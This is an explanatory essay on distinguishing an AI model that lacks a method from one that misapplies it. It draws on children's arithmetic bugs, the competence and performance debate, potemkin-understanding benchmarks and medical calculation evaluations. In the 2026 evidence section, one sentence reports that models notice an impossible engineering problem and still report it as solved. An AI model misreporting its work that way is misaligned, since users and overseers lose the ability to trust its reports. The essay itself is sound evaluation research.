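# How to tell whether an AI model lacks a method or misapplies one it has

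## What it means to have a method and misapply it

A language model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the method the problem calls for, or because it has the method and misapplies it. A method is a procedure that gives the right result when its conditions hold and its steps are done correctly. A model can misapply one by using it on the wrong kind of problem, using the wrong values or getting a step wrong. The answer looks the same either way, but the remedy differs. A model that lacks the method has to get it from training or from the question itself, while a model that misapplied it may need only a clearer question, a second attempt or a check of its working. Researchers who try to tell the two apart draw on older work about how children get sums wrong, and about how much one can conclude about a person or an animal from a failed test.

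Suppose two pupils try 62 − 37, which is 25. The first always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, even when the smaller is on top, and answers 35. The second knows how to borrow but miscalculates 12 − 7 as 4 and answers 24. If both try ten more subtractions that need borrowing, the first will get all ten wrong, and anyone who has spotted the rule can predict the wrong answers. The second will probably get all ten right. The 35 is a systematic error, which recurs in the same form because the pupil follows a wrong rule. The 24 is a slip, an occasional error by someone who usually gets the same thing right.

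### Slips and systematic errors

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who were building computer tutors in the 1970s, made this distinction exact. They wrote the correct procedure for subtraction as a kind of program and then made small changes to it, such as deleting a step. Each changed procedure is a "bug", and it gives an answer to every subtraction problem, so one can compare its answers with a child's. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), they wanted to explain why a pupil makes a mistake, not just to identify it, and they tried their system on 1,300 pupils and 20,000 test items.

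An example from VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, shows why the extra precision is useful. Some pupils borrow across a zero without changing the zero to a nine. If we say only that such a pupil "has trouble with zeros", we can predict that they will get 305 − 117 wrong and 315 − 117 right. Knowing the bug also lets us predict their wrong answer, which is 98 instead of 188. By 1983, a program by Burton had found 76 different bugs in the subtraction of several thousand pupils.

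Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, say that a child "has" a bug only if the bug generates the child's answers to a whole test. The opening sum shows why one answer isn't enough. A pupil who borrows properly but forgets to take one from the tens column also gets 35 for 62 − 37, since 12 − 7 is 5 and 6 − 3 is 3. So the 35 fits a pupil who always takes the smaller digit from the larger, a pupil who always forgets to reduce the tens, and a pupil who forgot it just this once. Ben Zeev's example of the smaller-from-larger bug, 63 − 29, is a much better test item because that bug gives 46, forgetting to reduce the tens gives 44, and the right answer is 34. A sum like 75 − 32 can't reveal either bug, because no column needs borrowing and both bugs give the right answer, 43.

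A wrong rule can give right answers over a whole class of problems, and some bugs probably begin that way. Of 375 pupils with bugs, VanLehn counted six who always borrowed from the leftmost column, so that 365 − 109 came out as 166 instead of 256. Every curriculum he knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the leftmost column is also the one next to the units, so the rule works there. The rule has a validity condition, meaning something that must be true of a problem for the method to apply, and nobody had shown these children a problem that didn't meet it.

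Such a pupil can be described either as lacking the general method of borrowing or as misapplying a two-column method to three columns. It is useful to find out whether he can also use the general method, because if he can, a reminder may be enough, and if he can't, someone has to teach it to him.

Whether an error repeats does not reliably show whether it is systematic or a slip. Brown and VanLehn had assumed that a bug in a child would be as stable as a bug in a program, and they report that their first reaction to data suggesting otherwise was "shock and disbelief". Their explanation was that a pupil whose procedure lacks a step gets stuck and improvises. He may skip the operation or swap the digits, and he may improvise differently on another day, so one gap produces several patterns of error, sometimes within a single test. Their evidence for this shifting was thin in 1980, but the mere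 possibility means that wrong answers that vary from one attempt to the next do not prove that the pupil has the method. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) also puts the share of children whom the subtraction programs could not diagnose at about half.

Psychologists who study adults draw a similar distinction but base it on intention. Donald Norman defined a slip as an action the person did not intend, and argued that slips are common among competent adults. James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), contrasted slips, where the plan is sound but the execution fails, with mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. Among mistakes, he distinguished misapplying a good rule from applying a bad one. Misapplying a good rule is the closest human counterpart to many language model errors. But intention is a poor guide with a model, so the working definition of a slip has to rest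 on frequency, as an error on something the model usually gets right.

### Five stages at which an error can enter

Solving a problem involves recognising what kind of problem it is, recalling a method, reading the inputs, carrying out the steps and reporting the result. Suppose a shop's stock list shows 62 jars on Monday and 68 on Tuesday, and the question is how many of Monday's jars remain after the shop sells 37.

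| Stage | What goes wrong | Kind of error | Answer instead of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | The solver takes it for an addition | Selection error | 99 |
| Recalling a method | The solver never learned to borrow and takes smaller from larger | Missing method | 35 |
| Taking in the inputs | The solver uses Tuesday's 68 | Input error | 31 |
| Carrying out the steps | The solver makes 12 − 7 into 4 | Execution error | 24 |
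| Reporting the result | The solver reaches 25 and writes 52 | Execution error in the last step | 52 |

A selection error means using a method where its validity conditions fail, or passing over the method that fits. The second half of that definition complicates the recall stage, because a solver who didn't think of borrowing here has made a selection error only if they had learned to borrow. Selection, input and execution errors are all application errors, meaning failures in using an available method, and any of them can be a slip or systematic. For example, someone who understands subtraction perfectly but always reads the wrong row of the stock list makes a systematic input error.

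People who see only the final answer can easily place the error at the wrong stage. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher had thought his arithmetic errors were random for much of the school year. When a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the carry digit and forgot the units digit. In one word problem, a family had driven 2,975 miles and had 1,828 still to go. He recognised that he had to add and used the right numbers, but answered 3,191 instead of 4,803. His teacher concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well. But his error was entirely in the fourth stage, so more practice at reading problems would not have corrected it.

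### How a language model produces an answer

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, use the term "large language model" broadly, for a large model built on the transformer (a neural-network design) that processes language, computer code, images or commands to other software. In its basic form the model learns from a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. To answer a question, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it usually draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This drawing is called sampling. Because of it, the same model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly a minute later, with nothing about the model having changed.

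Many models write out their reasoning, called the trace or chain of thought, before they answer. This text is part of the computation, since each token in it becomes input for the tokens after it. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites theoretical results by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer that must answer immediately cannot solve many problems that need a sequence of steps, and that each further token it writes extends what it can compute. This is much like a pupil who gets a sum wrong in his head but right on paper.

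Post-training is the training that developers give a model after its initial training on text. For models that write long traces, it typically includes worked examples of reasoning that developers have selected, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a program finds its answer correct. Post-training may teach the model a method it lacked or just make it more likely to use one it already had, and a higher score afterwards does not show which happened.

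### Three senses of having a method

The claim that a model has a method may mean that it can state the method, that it can use the method under good conditions, or that it uses the method reliably without prompting. People often have one of these abilities without another. Most native speakers of English, for example, conjugate "to swim" correctly but could not state the rule for irregular verbs. Models also show more than one such mismatch, the best known being a model that defines a concept correctly but then cannot use it.

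Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank showed language models pairs of sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better. Hu and Frank also measured which sentence each model gave the higher probability. The two measures disagreed, and the models often did better on the probability measure. A model could give the grammatical sentence the higher probability and still fail to identify it when asked.

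A model may fail a task without prompting but succeed under good conditions, as a dispute over nested clauses shows. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects. Lampinen then pointed out that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task. When he gave the models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as the participants or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the participants had faced. Both experiments were sound, but anyone asking only whether the model could do the task would have got a different answer from each.

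Which sense of having a method matters depends on who is asking. A developer deciding whether to retrain a model wants to know what it can do under good conditions. Someone relying on its answer to an ordinary question needs it to use the method reliably without examples or hints, and success under good conditions is weak evidence that it will.

### Competence and performance

Most of this debate uses the terms "competence" and "performance", which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense. One who gets lost in a sentence with many nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run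 out of working memory. But an English speaker who understands no Mandarin lacks the knowledge itself, so better circumstances wouldn't help them understand it.

Millière and Rathkopf define performance and competence without using the word "knowledge", because it is a loaded word to apply to a machine. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have similarly proposed that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. Requiring reliability is an advantage, because one lucky success then counts for little. But it is hard to say what trying means for a system that may have no intentions.

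Another approach measures competence by altering the model's internal representations. In *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023) start from a map of which properties of a problem should determine the answer, then alter the model's representation of one property at a time. The output should change as the map predicts if the property matters to the task, and stay the same if it doesn't. Competence is the average agreement between the model and the map under these changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, two small and now very old models, on 14 tasks about word meanings, so their work is more useful as a definition of competence than as evidence about current systems.

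Under all these definitions, a system can fail at something it is able to do, and Millière and Rathkopf think that researchers on language models neglect this possibility. Critics readily ask whether a model that does well had memorised the answers or found a shortcut, but far fewer ask whether something other than a lack of ability got in the way of a model that does badly. The obstacle may be an extra demand in the test, such as having to report a judgment about grammar as "1" or "2", or a limit on computation. Muennighoff and colleagues found that a model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it could write a longer reasoning trace, so a failure under a tight limit is weak evidence of what the model can do.

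A model may also misapply a method because another process in the same network interferes with it. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network formed a general circuit for the task, but answers it had memorised earlier kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed them. This is about as close as anyone has come to observing a system that has a method and still gets the answer wrong, though it was a toy network with a single task.

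Millière and Rathkopf also warn against refusing to credit a model with an ability because its procedure is unlike a person's. A network can add if its procedure works for any pair of numbers, however unusual that procedure is. A giant table of memorised sums does not qualify, because it has no answer for sums outside it.

### When an excuse for failure holds

If the distinction is used loosely, a model's defenders can blame any error on imperfect conditions, and no result could ever show that the model lacks a method. A dispute from 2023 and 2024 shows that this danger is real. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at letter puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?". Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse with a scrambled alphabet, and concluded that they had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues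 replied that the scrambled puzzles require counting along the alphabet, which the models did badly without software to help.

Millière and Rathkopf, who side with Webb's group, offer two conditions for deciding whether that is an explanation or an excuse. The extra demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the ability in question. An experiment can settle the first by giving the model a reliable way to count and checking whether the gap closes. The second depends on how the ability is defined, and people can reasonably disagree about that, because one could argue that keeping one's place in an unfamiliar sequence is part of solving a new analogy. Researchers should therefore settle the definition before they see the scores.

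Psychologists who work with infants and animals have faced the same problem for decades, and their practice is the best reply to the objection. They identify the condition that might be hiding an ability, remove it, and accept the result. For example, babies drop their toys, which might mean that they do not expect things to fall or only that they control their hands badly. Researchers therefore used a test that did not require babies to use their hands, showing them objects that seemed to float without support. The babies stared longer at these than at objects resting on a surface, which supported the explanation that poor hand control had hidden their expectation that things fall.

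Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, possibly because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky with people and taught him sign language instead. He picked up some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Firestone compares this to the image-recognition networks that Kim and colleagues trained to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine networks stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million. Neither low visual acuity nor a restricted set of answers could explain the failure. Firestone grants that a more accommodating test might still reveal the ability, but fewer alternative explanations remain as each one is ruled out.

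The same approach works for the pupil who answered 35. Suppose his teacher says that he can borrow and was just rushing. If that is right, he should answer 34 to 63 − 29 when given an hour, and if he still answers 46, the teacher should drop the claim. But if the teacher first works through an example of borrowing on the board, the pupil's correct answers afterward are little evidence that he could borrow the day before, because he may have just learned how. Lampinen's prompts raise the same doubt, because a few worked examples can teach a model the rule as well as remind it what the task is. A fairer test would use examples that show the format of the task but leave out the disputed step.

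## Asking the model to state the method

The simplest way to find out whether a model has a method is to ask for it. An evaluator asks the model to state a rule, definition or algorithm, then sets a task that needs it. If the model states the method correctly but fails the task, this suggests that it has the method and misapplied it, but the inference is less reliable for models than for people, who usually learn a rule by using it. A pupil who can explain when to borrow in subtraction has probably done dozens of sums that required it. A language model's training text contains the same explanation many times, and the model can learn to reproduce it whether or not it can subtract.

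### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) begins with why exams work for people. Suppose someone believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables instead of five, seven and five. Every haiku they write will be wrong in the same way, and a question about the definition will reveal the mistake. If all human misunderstandings are this regular, a few well-chosen questions can rule them out. The paper calls such a set a keystone.

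"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each piece of text, such as a definition or a poem, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let f* be the correct interpretation and F_h the set of interpretations people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of texts such that any f in F_h that agrees with f* on all of S must be f*. So passing the keystone proves understanding only if the test-taker's interpretation belongs to F_h. A language model might agree with f* on the keystone but differ from it elsewhere, which the paper calls potemkin understanding.

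The theory overestimates people. Even programs that had a list of dozens of known subtraction bugs could diagnose only about half of children, so human misunderstandings are not always few or regular. Students also memorise definitions they can't use, as a critic on the forum LessWrong points out in *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*. But even if the theory is wrong about people, the worry about models could still be right.

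Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define each one. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then measured the potemkin rate, which is the share of further questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly.

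| Task | What the model had to do | Answers graded | Wrong after a correct definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Decide whether an example fits the concept | 2,030 | 27.5% |
| Generating | Write an example that meets extra constraints | 224 | 40% |
| Editing | Change an example so that it fits, or stops fitting | 791 | 40% |

The paper gives the classification rate as 0.55. This is twice the error rate, because guessing would get half of these questions right and the researchers wanted 1 to mean guessing. A model that knew 45% of the answers and guessed the rest would have a rate of about 0.55. In the conference version, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall figure as 0.44, but the seven models' rates there still average 0.55.

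In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes. When asked to finish a line with a word that rhymes with "out", it chose "soft". It also correctly answered that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme.

### What else the tasks demanded

Failure on one of these tasks is evidence that the model doesn't understand the concept only if the task required little else, and some required a lot more. For example, an outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. To show that it could use this idea, a model had to build a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, sometimes without repeating any number. Someone who understands the idea could still make a mistake building the table.

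The extra constraint looks impossible to satisfy for symmetric games. It required every number in the table to be unique across both players, but the players in a symmetric game get the same payoff whenever they make the same choice, so some numbers have to repeat. This affects only one of the 32 concepts, so it can't explain many of the failures.

Failure rates varied widely by subject. Averaged over the seven models, the failure rate for generating examples was 71% in game theory, 40% for literary techniques and 16% for biases. About four-fifths of the edits also came from game theory, so the overall 40% failure rate for editing mostly reflects how the models handled payoff tables. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in generating or editing examples of biases, but it misclassified 31% of the Reddit posts that tested the same biases. The correct label for each post was the majority view of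 three psychologists, and a model can disagree with that view without misunderstanding the bias.

Some failures are much harder to excuse. GPT-4o stated that two sides of a triangle must together exceed the third, then failed to name a length that would form a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, though anything between 5 and 9 works. Haikus are an intermediate case. Counting syllables is awkward for a system that processes tokens, but it is also most of what the definition of a haiku requires. Millière and Rathkopf hold that a demand can excuse a failure only if it is independent of the ability in question, and syllable counting doesn't meet that condition.

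Mancoridis and colleagues didn't measure how people do on the same tasks. They picked examples of mistakes that they judged people who understood the concepts wouldn't make. The LessWrong critic suspects that people would fail less often than the models, which is plausible but a guess. (The critic's post halves all three failure rates, but the researchers had doubled only the first, so the post's 20% for generating and editing should be 40%.) The rates show that a correct definition is a poor predictor of correct use in these models, but without a human baseline they don't show that no person would give the same combination of answers.

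A correct definition is better evidence that a model can apply a concept when the model also has to classify examples correctly. When Mancoridis and colleagues required four correct classifications as well as the definition, the share of cases in which a model then answered ten further questions correctly rose from 0.19 to 0.40. They call this gain modest, but the success rate roughly doubled on a strict standard. A model that is right nine times in ten would get all ten questions right only about 35% of the time.

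They also tested each model's consistency by asking it for an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, whether the example fitted. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which writes a long reasoning trace before answering, did so in only 2%, yet it failed 52% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o can't have been following a single wrong rule when it contradicted itself. DeepSeek-R1's errors could come from a consistent misreading of either the concepts or what the graders wanted.

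In a last, automated test, models wrote new questions, answered them and graded their own answers, and the grades were wrong about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding. But in their own example, a model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. That could be a grading error by a model that understands cousins.

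### Explaining a procedure and carrying it out

It is easier to agree on what counts as using a method in arithmetic. Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, asked Claude Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11. It answered that 9.11 is larger by 0.21, when 9.9 is larger by 0.79. Yet it could explain how to line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit, and it correctly compared the same two numbers as an example. GPT-4o also explained the procedure and got the comparison wrong.

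The correct illustration shows that the model could carry out the method once it had written it down, but it didn't use the method when the question came without the explanation. We can't tell from one wrong reply whether this was a slip or a systematic error.

Zhang thinks the cause is the transformer architecture itself. He argues that a network represents "9.11" by averaging over all its uses, including dates and software versions, which interferes with treating it as a number. He also argues that the feed-forward layers, which have to produce the result of a calculation, store patterns instead of computing, and that training a network to predict the next token gives it no way to connect the description of a procedure with carrying it out.

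His evidence for this comes mostly from LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023. It continued "9.11 is a" with words like "tragedy" and "9.9 is a" with words like "decimal". It also represented instructions for arithmetic in a different region from the sums. But instructions and sums are very different kinds of text, and a network would probably represent them differently even if it used the instructions to do the sums.

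Zhang's mathematical argument is weaker. He proves that a feed-forward layer, whose output consists of straight-line pieces, cannot multiply exactly over an unbounded range. But a transformer also has attention layers, which are not limited to straight-line pieces, and nobody needs it to multiply numbers of unlimited size. He also wrongly claims that multiplication lies outside TC0, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Multiplying whole numbers is a standard example of a problem in TC0.

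Zhang's own multiplication results also fit the architectural explanation badly. On five-digit numbers without written steps, Claude Sonnet 4 got 10.5% right, and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got none. When Zhang supplied the breakdown into steps, Claude got all 20 problems right, Gemini got 19 and GPT-4o got one. GPT-4o did at least 95% of the individual steps correctly and nearly always went wrong in the final addition. All three models share the architecture, so it can't explain why Claude scored 100% and GPT-4o 5%. At ten digits all three scored zero, again mostly because of the addition, so there is a limit on how much they could carry out, but it varies with the model and the length of the problem.

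Zhang predicted that models trained to reason would keep the gap between explaining and executing. Later evidence is indirect but counts against the prediction. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that leading physics benchmarks are close to saturation after experts re-graded the answers, and a model could hardly score that well if it were generally unable to carry out procedures it can describe. Zhang regards a written trace as a way to work around the gap without closing it. If so, his limit applies to what a network can do without writing anything down, which matters little to someone using a model that writes out its working.

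### Predicting how an algorithm will perform

More recently, Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could go beyond stating or using an algorithm and predict how well it would perform. They took four algorithms that infer from data which variables cause which, ran each 100 times on each of 13 datasets, and scored the results on four measures. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then predicted a range for each score. The predicted range contained the true average in 15.9% of 1,664 comparisons, while random ranges contained it 36.5% of the time. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better than random, at 39.4%.

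Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that models can describe an algorithm's assumptions but can't turn that knowledge into realistic expectations. However, they didn't grade any descriptions of the algorithms. They assumed the models had the knowledge, so ignorance might explain some of the failures. Two of their three prompts asked only for numbers, and they averaged the ranges from all three before scoring, which hides any benefit from the prompt that asked for reasoning.

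The scoring also rewards wide ranges. Three of the four measures always lie between 0 and 1, so a model that answered "0 to 1" every time would have scored perfectly on them without giving the user any information. The low scores show that the models placed their ranges badly, which is a good reason not to choose an algorithm based on a model's forecast. But they are weak evidence about whether the models lack the algorithms, because a statistician could run one of these algorithms perfectly without knowing how it would score on an unfamiliar network of 60 variables. The study also had no human experts for comparison.

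The researchers suspect that Claude's better score came from memorised benchmark results. If so, Claude should have done worse on the four newly made datasets than on the nine well-known ones, but it did better (47% against 36%). They point to one algorithm, LiNGAM, on which its hits fell from 17 of 36 on the well-known datasets to 5 of 16 on the new ones, but three more hits on the new ones would have reversed that drop.

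### When a model cannot report what it can do

Asking for the method can also make a model look worse than it is. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared a model's answers about sentences with its probabilities, as Hu and Frank did. For example, a model may give "are" a higher probability than "is" after "The keys to the cabinet" and still choose "is" when asked which word is likely to come next.

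Hu and Levy tried this on six models, three Flan-T5 models from Google and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. Reading off the probabilities nearly always gave a better score than asking the model. The two measures agreed less as the question moved further from simple word prediction. Models that scored above chance judged grammar better when they saw both sentences of a pair than when they saw one alone.

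Hu and Levy conclude that failing a question about grammar is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammar. They suggest treating the probabilities a model assigns to text as its competence and its replies to questions as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this kind of distinction for language models. He argues that a person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but more time doesn't help a network, so its failures are failures of competence. Hu and Levy reply that a model can also do better under different conditions, since worked examples or writing out its steps can correct its errors.

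These models are now outdated, and the comparison is often impossible with closed models because developers restrict access to the probabilities. But the warning also applies to methods. A model that explains borrowing badly may still subtract well, and researchers who study networks' internal workings have found cases where a model's description of its own procedure doesn't match what it did.

### Evidence from 2026

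Nobody appears to have rerun the potemkin benchmark on the models of 2026, so its failure rates may not be current. Newer evidence comes from other tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* examines 45 questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got right at most once in four attempts. On one question, about a projectile that explodes, all four attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to the fragments' landing points, where it does not hold. A model this strong can almost certainly state the principle, so asking for it would not have predicted the error. Models can also *notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) and still report it as solved, although newer models do this less.

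Sometimes the method a model states is wrong or incomplete. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), three models had to work out the rules of a world that follows Aristotle's physics, state them and make predictions. Gemini failed all five of its trials, four of them because it brought Newtonian ideas into the rules. It also left out any rule to keep a thrown object moving, and in two trials it predicted that an arrow would fall straight down. This is the reverse of a potemkin, because the prediction followed from the stated rules, which were incomplete.

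### What a correct statement establishes

If a model can state the method correctly, a wrong answer is unlikely to come from never having encountered it. If the model then does better with the method in its prompt, that is probably because the prompt led it to use the method, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in its illustration. A correct statement does not show that the model will recognise when a problem calls for the method or carry out the steps without error.

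An evaluator can learn more by asking the model when the method fails as well as how it works, since many errors come from using a good method where it isn't valid. Asking in a separate conversation from the task is best, because the explanation may otherwise help the model with the task, like the teacher's worked example on the board. The task should include several problems on which the likely wrong rules give different answers, as 63 − 29 does for borrowing.

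## Scoring each stage and supplying the formula in medical calculation

An evaluator can find where a solution went wrong by checking each stage separately, or by supplying what one stage needs and seeing whether the answer improves. Asking the model to state the method doesn't show this. Researchers have tried both tests on the same task, calculating a clinical score from a patient's notes. The task suits these tests because each score has a published formula, so an evaluator can check whether the model used it and can also add it to the prompt.

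The Cockcroft–Gault equation, for example, estimates how fast the kidneys clear creatinine, a waste product, from the blood. For a man, it is (140 − age) × weight in kilograms ÷ (72 × creatinine in mg/dL). *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a 51-year-old man weighing 49 kg whose creatinine was 1.0 at an outpatient clinic and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The task calls for the reading from his first admission, which is 2.0, so the answer is 89 × 49 ÷ 144, or 30.3 millilitres a minute.

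GLM-4.7, a mid-range model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, used the clinic's reading, which would give 60.6. When Krohn-Grimberghe asked for the date of the man's first admission, the model gave the date of the clinic visit but also mentioned the emergency visit. It had found both visits but counted the clinic appointment as an admission. This is an input error, which a better formula or better arithmetic would not have corrected.

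### MedCalc-Bench

Most of this research uses *MEDCALC-BENCH* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,047 cases covering 55 calculators that were popular on MDCalc, a website for clinicians. Each case has a patient note, a question and an answer. Thirty-six of the calculators are equations like Cockcroft–Gault, and 19 are scoring rules, which add up points for things like age or symptoms. For most equations, an answer passes if it is within 5% of the answer key, but answers for scoring rules and dates must match exactly.

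GPT-4, the best model at the time, got 37.9% right when it wrote out its reasoning and 50.9% when the prompt also contained a worked example for the same calculator. These scores are now dated, but Khandekar and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by whether the first error in each was in the formula, the values or the arithmetic, and later researchers have built on this idea.

### Scoring the stages

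Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, had a second language model act as a judge. It checked the formula, the values taken from the note, the arithmetic and the final answer, and a case counted as correct only if all four were right. They defined two measures for each step k:

- Conditional correctness: CC_k = P(step k is right | all earlier steps are right)
- First-error attribution rate: FE_k = P(all earlier steps are right and step k is wrong | the case fails)

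Suppose a model attempts 100 cases. It has the right formula in 80, the right values as well in 60 of those, and the right arithmetic as well in 51 of those. (This leaves out the separate check on the final answer.)

| Stage | Cases that reach it | Right | Conditional correctness | First errors | Share of the 49 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 100 | 80 | 80% | 20 | 41% |
| Values | 80 | 60 | 75% | 20 | 41% |
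| Arithmetic | 60 | 51 | 85% | 9 | 18% |

The formula and the values each account for 20 failures, but the model is worse at the values, because it had only 80 chances to get them wrong. If someone supplied the right formula in all 100 cases and the other two conditional rates stayed the same, the model would get roughly 64 right (100 × 0.75 × 0.85). Those rates might change, though, because a case with an obscure formula may also have harder arithmetic.

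GPT-4's results from 2024 show why the conditional rates are needed. Without a worked example, the model first went wrong on the formula in 35 of every 100 cases, on the values in 19 and on the arithmetic in 8. With the example, the figures were 20, 13 and 16. Arithmetic errors doubled partly because 67 cases now reached the arithmetic without an earlier error, compared with 46 before. Among the cases that got that far, the share with correct arithmetic fell only from 83% to 76%, so about half of the extra errors came from the increase in cases.

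When Wang and colleagues scored every stage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%. They conclude that marking only the final answer hides a lot of faulty reasoning. That is probably right, but they also replaced the 5% margin with a much tighter one (0.005 for an answer with two decimal places). It is hard to know how much of the fall came from this change, because they told the judge to accept small rounding differences in the arithmetic.

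In one of their cases, a model had to correct a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar using Hillier's equation, which adds 0.024 × (glucose − 100) to the measured sodium. With a sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527, the answer is 137.2. The model added 0.016 × 527 instead and got 135.4. MedCalc-Bench accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1, so it counted the model's answer as correct. The judge found that the values and the arithmetic were right but the formula was wrong.

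The 0.016 probably comes from a published formula, though Wang and colleagues describe it as a hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) points out that many references still use an older correction by Katz, which adds 1.6 for every 100 units of glucose, a factor of 0.016. The model seems to have mixed up two published formulas and left out the subtraction of 100. It may well have been able to produce Hillier's factor too, and a wrong mark for the formula doesn't show whether it could.

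The same problem affects the error categories. Wang and colleagues sort errors into eight:

- choosing the wrong formula or distorting the right one
- taking the wrong value from the note
- misjudging what a finding means clinically
- leaving out a required value
- omitting or misusing an adjustment for sex, race or age
- failing to convert units
- getting the arithmetic wrong
- rounding badly

Most of these are clearly input or execution errors. But the first category combines selection errors with cases where the model never had the correct formula, and an evaluator needs to tell the two apart.

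We can check whether the categories measure what they should by helping the model with one stage and seeing which errors decrease. Wang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When they supplied the formula, formula errors fell from 757 to 211, while arithmetic errors fell only from 426 to 318. When the model instead wrote a program to do the calculation, arithmetic errors fell to 91 and formula errors stayed about the same, at 776. This is good evidence that the judge can distinguish the two kinds of error. Supplying the formula also cut the number of wrong values from 301 to 213, presumably because the formula shows which values are needed from the note. So a wrong value can result from lacking the formula.

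To test the judge against people, two medical experts and two students marked answers to 46 questions. The judge agreed with the experts on the formula in 90% of cases, on the values in 78% and on the arithmetic in 88%. The experts agreed with each other in 85%, 85% and 89% of cases, so the judge was about as reliable as an expert except on the values. It did worse at naming the type of error, and for all six types that the researchers report, the students' labels were closer to the experts' than the judge's.

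The scores also depend heavily on the judge. When a model calculated without writing a program, a DeepSeek judge classified the first error as arithmetic in 32% of failures, GPT-4o-mini in 17% and GPT-4.1 in 7%. All three judges found that a program helped, so stage scoring is fairly good for comparing two versions of a system. But a single judge isn't a reliable measure of how many failures are due to arithmetic.

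The stages can also be too coarse. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on questions about patients' vital signs. Most found a single reading at a stated time in over 85% of cases, but some scored below 15% when they had to compare readings or count how many met a condition. Accuracy also fell when the same readings appeared in the style of a doctor's note. A model that gets a value wrong may therefore be able to read numbers but be bad at working out which one the question needs.

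### Putting the formula in the prompt

Stage scoring can show that the model used the wrong formula, but not whether it could have used the right one. An open-book test can show this by putting the needed method in the prompt. Krohn-Grimberghe ran one on MedCalc-Bench Verified, a later version of the benchmark with 1,100 cases. He added the calculator's specification (its formula or scoring table and a list of the values it needs, with units) to the prompt.

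GLM-4.6V, another Zhipu model, rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. GLM-4.7, which he tested on only 275 cases, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. He then added detailed guidance on how to choose the right hospital visit and work through the calculation. This made almost no difference. GLM-4.6V gained half a point and GLM-4.7 lost one and a half. The guidance corrected the case of the man with two creatinine readings, but the overall result suggests that few failures came from not knowing the order of the steps.

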